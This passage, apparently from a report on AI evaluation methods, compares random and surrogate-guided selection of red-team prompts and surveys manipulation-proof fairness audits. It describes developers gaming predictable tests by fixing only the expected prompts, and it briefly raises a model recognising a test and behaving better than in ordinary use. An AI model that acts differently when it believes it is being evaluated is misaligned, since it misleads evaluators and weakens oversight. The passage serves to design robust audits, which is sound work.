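Random selection limits an attacker's average influence on the score to the share of the pool the attacker controls, but it doesn't reduce that share. An attacker who supplies 20 per cent of the pool still supplies about 20 per cent of the sample. In the 1,000-prompt example, random selection has a standard error of 2.4 points, compared with 1.4 for Neyman allocation with a good surrogate. Reserving only 20 of the 100 runs for uniform random draws loses less precision but provides a weak check. Those 20 runs give a standard error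 of about 5.3 points, so they could not reliably expose an estimate of 11.6 per cent when the true rate is 5.9 per cent.

Secrecy may help more here than it did in the training experiments. To be sure of getting an item selected, an attacker has to predict how the surrogate will behave, and the evaluator can keep the surrogate private. An outsider would also have to guess how the model under test will respond. The model's developer knows how it responds, and could also predict the selection if the evaluator used the model's own confidence to choose items. A private surrogate from another model family is therefore safer when the attacker could be the developer.

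### Fixing only the items likely to come up

A developer can exploit a predictable selection without adding anything to the pool. Given the same surrogate and early results, a deterministic rule always chooses the same items. Even an adaptive test can be predictable, which is one reason ATLAS randomises its choice among the top questions.

Suppose a red team runs the same 50 prompts from the 1,000-prompt pool on every release, and 40 of them cause failures. The developer trains the next version to refuse exactly those 40. The next test finds no failures, although 19 other prompts in the pool still cause them. A random sample of 100 prompts from the pool would have about an 85 per cent chance of including at least one of those 19.

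The sample would still make the fix look better than it is. The failure rate in the pool has fallen from 5.9 to 1.9 per cent, but if the model learned only to refuse those exact wordings, newly written prompts of the same kinds would still cause failures 5.9 per cent of the time. Random selection prevents the developer from preparing for just a small part of the pool, but the evaluator needs new or secret items to detect preparation for the whole pool.

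Weighted draws also give an unbiased estimate for the pool after such a fix, but they may no longer be more precise than an even sample. If the developer removes every failure from the 100 risky prompts, the pool's failure rate is 0.9 per cent. An evaluator who keeps the old allocation of 36 risky and 64 easy runs then has a standard error of 1.1 points, compared with 0.9 for an even sample, because the surrogate still directs runs to prompts that no longer produce failures.

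Some developers may have trained on leaked items without meaning to. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) shows that detecting and removing those items still leaves scores somewhat inflated unless the detector is nearly perfect. Its example is a detector that misses about 14 per cent of leaked items and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones.

Suppose a model correctly answers 60 per cent of clean questions and all leaked ones. If 300 of 1,000 questions have leaked, it scores 72 per cent before removal and 62.5 per cent afterwards. If 800 have leaked, removal lowers its score from 92 per cent to only about 75 per cent. These figures assume that the detector is equally accurate on easy and hard questions. If it isn't, the remaining questions may no longer represent the benchmark, as *When Benchmarks Leak* also warns.

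The model being evaluated might recognise a test and behave better than it does in ordinary use. Active selection could make the test easier to recognise, because the prompts that a surrogate rates as most dangerous may look least like ordinary requests. No experiment appears to have measured this effect. Random selection would help only if the pool also contained ordinary-looking prompts, and a sample of prompts from real use would probably help more.

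### Audits that survive a change of model

A company can also pass an audit honestly and change its model afterwards. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) tried to choose test items whose results would limit such changes. They considered models that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. The auditor wants to know the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions.

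In their framework, the auditor knows what type of model the company uses, for example a linear classifier, but not which one. After the audit, the company may switch to any other model of that type that gives the same answers on the audited items. The auditor could detect a change in those answers by asking again. An audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if its estimate is within ε of the true gap for every model the company could switch to.

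A random sample can be accurate without meeting this standard. Suppose a model rejects everyone in one group, so the gap equals the other group's approval rate. That other group has 200 applicants. The auditor checks 100 of them at random and finds 50 approvals, which suggests a rate of 50 per cent. If the company's type of model can produce any pattern of decisions for this group, the company can keep those 100 answers and change the rest. The rate could then be anywhere from 25 per cent, if it rejects all the others, to 75 per cent, if it approves them all.

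Yan and Zhang's optimal method picks the item that would leave the least work to do if its answer were the least helpful one possible. Finding that item takes far too much computation, so they designed a practical version.

1. The auditor uses the answers so far to guess the company's model.
2. The auditor looks for two models of the allowed type that agree with the guess on a set of test items but have very different gaps.
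3. If their gaps differ by more than 2ε, the auditor adds items on which at least one of them disagrees with the guess, then returns to the second step.
4. Otherwise, the auditor runs the company's model on the set. If its answers match the guess, every model it could switch to has a gap within the same narrow range, and the auditor reports the midpoint. If not, the auditor corrects the guess and starts again.

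Active selection can save many queries when the model is of a simple type. A linear classifier with 20 features has only 21 parameters, so a few well-chosen queries rule out most alternatives. If the model can produce any pattern of decisions, its decision for one person can't be used to infer its decision for another.

Random selection is still valuable for measuring the model as it stands. In another of Yan and Zhang's examples, the model can decide freely about each of n people. About 24 random checks are enough to estimate the approval rate to within 25 percentage points with 90 per cent confidence, however large n is. An auditor using a deterministic rule would have to check more than half of the n people. Otherwise, the auditor could not distinguish a model that rejects everyone from one that approves only the people the rule skips.

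Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that no choice of items beats random sampling at limiting later changes if the model can fit any set of answers. The range of gaps still open to the company after the audit is then

2 − (share of group 1 audited + share of group 2 audited).

Before any testing, the gap can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2. Auditing 10 per cent of each group reduces the range only to 1.8, and reducing it to 0.1 would require auditing 95 per cent of each group. In this case, therefore, any selection, random or not, gives almost no protection after the audit.

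Godinot and colleagues also tested linear models, small neural networks and two kinds of decision trees on three tabular datasets about people, auditing 10 per cent of each. Models that could fit more patterns left more room for manipulation. For some of them, that room was close to its maximum of 2 on two of the datasets, while linear models left little room on the larger datasets. They conclude that regulators should have more access to models than just the ability to send queries.

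*Fairness Auditing* (2026) derives lower bounds on how far a company can manipulate an audit that uses a limited set of items. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) treats the audit as a game against a provider that tries to deceive the auditor. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) includes one person from every protected group in each query and hides the individual decisions from the auditor, partly to reduce the risk that an audit reveals enough to copy the model.

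All of this work concerns fairness, and no experiment on language models appears to have tested a manipulation-proof audit. Godinot and colleagues' result suggests that such an audit would be very hard to achieve, since large language models can fit an enormous range of responses. The consistency check is also weaker for language models, because a model that samples its words at random may give a different answer even if nobody has changed it. An evaluator can more easily tie each result to one version of the model and draw a new random sample of questions after every update. If each sample has 625 questions, which gives a standard error of 2 points, ten updates would take 6,250 runs.
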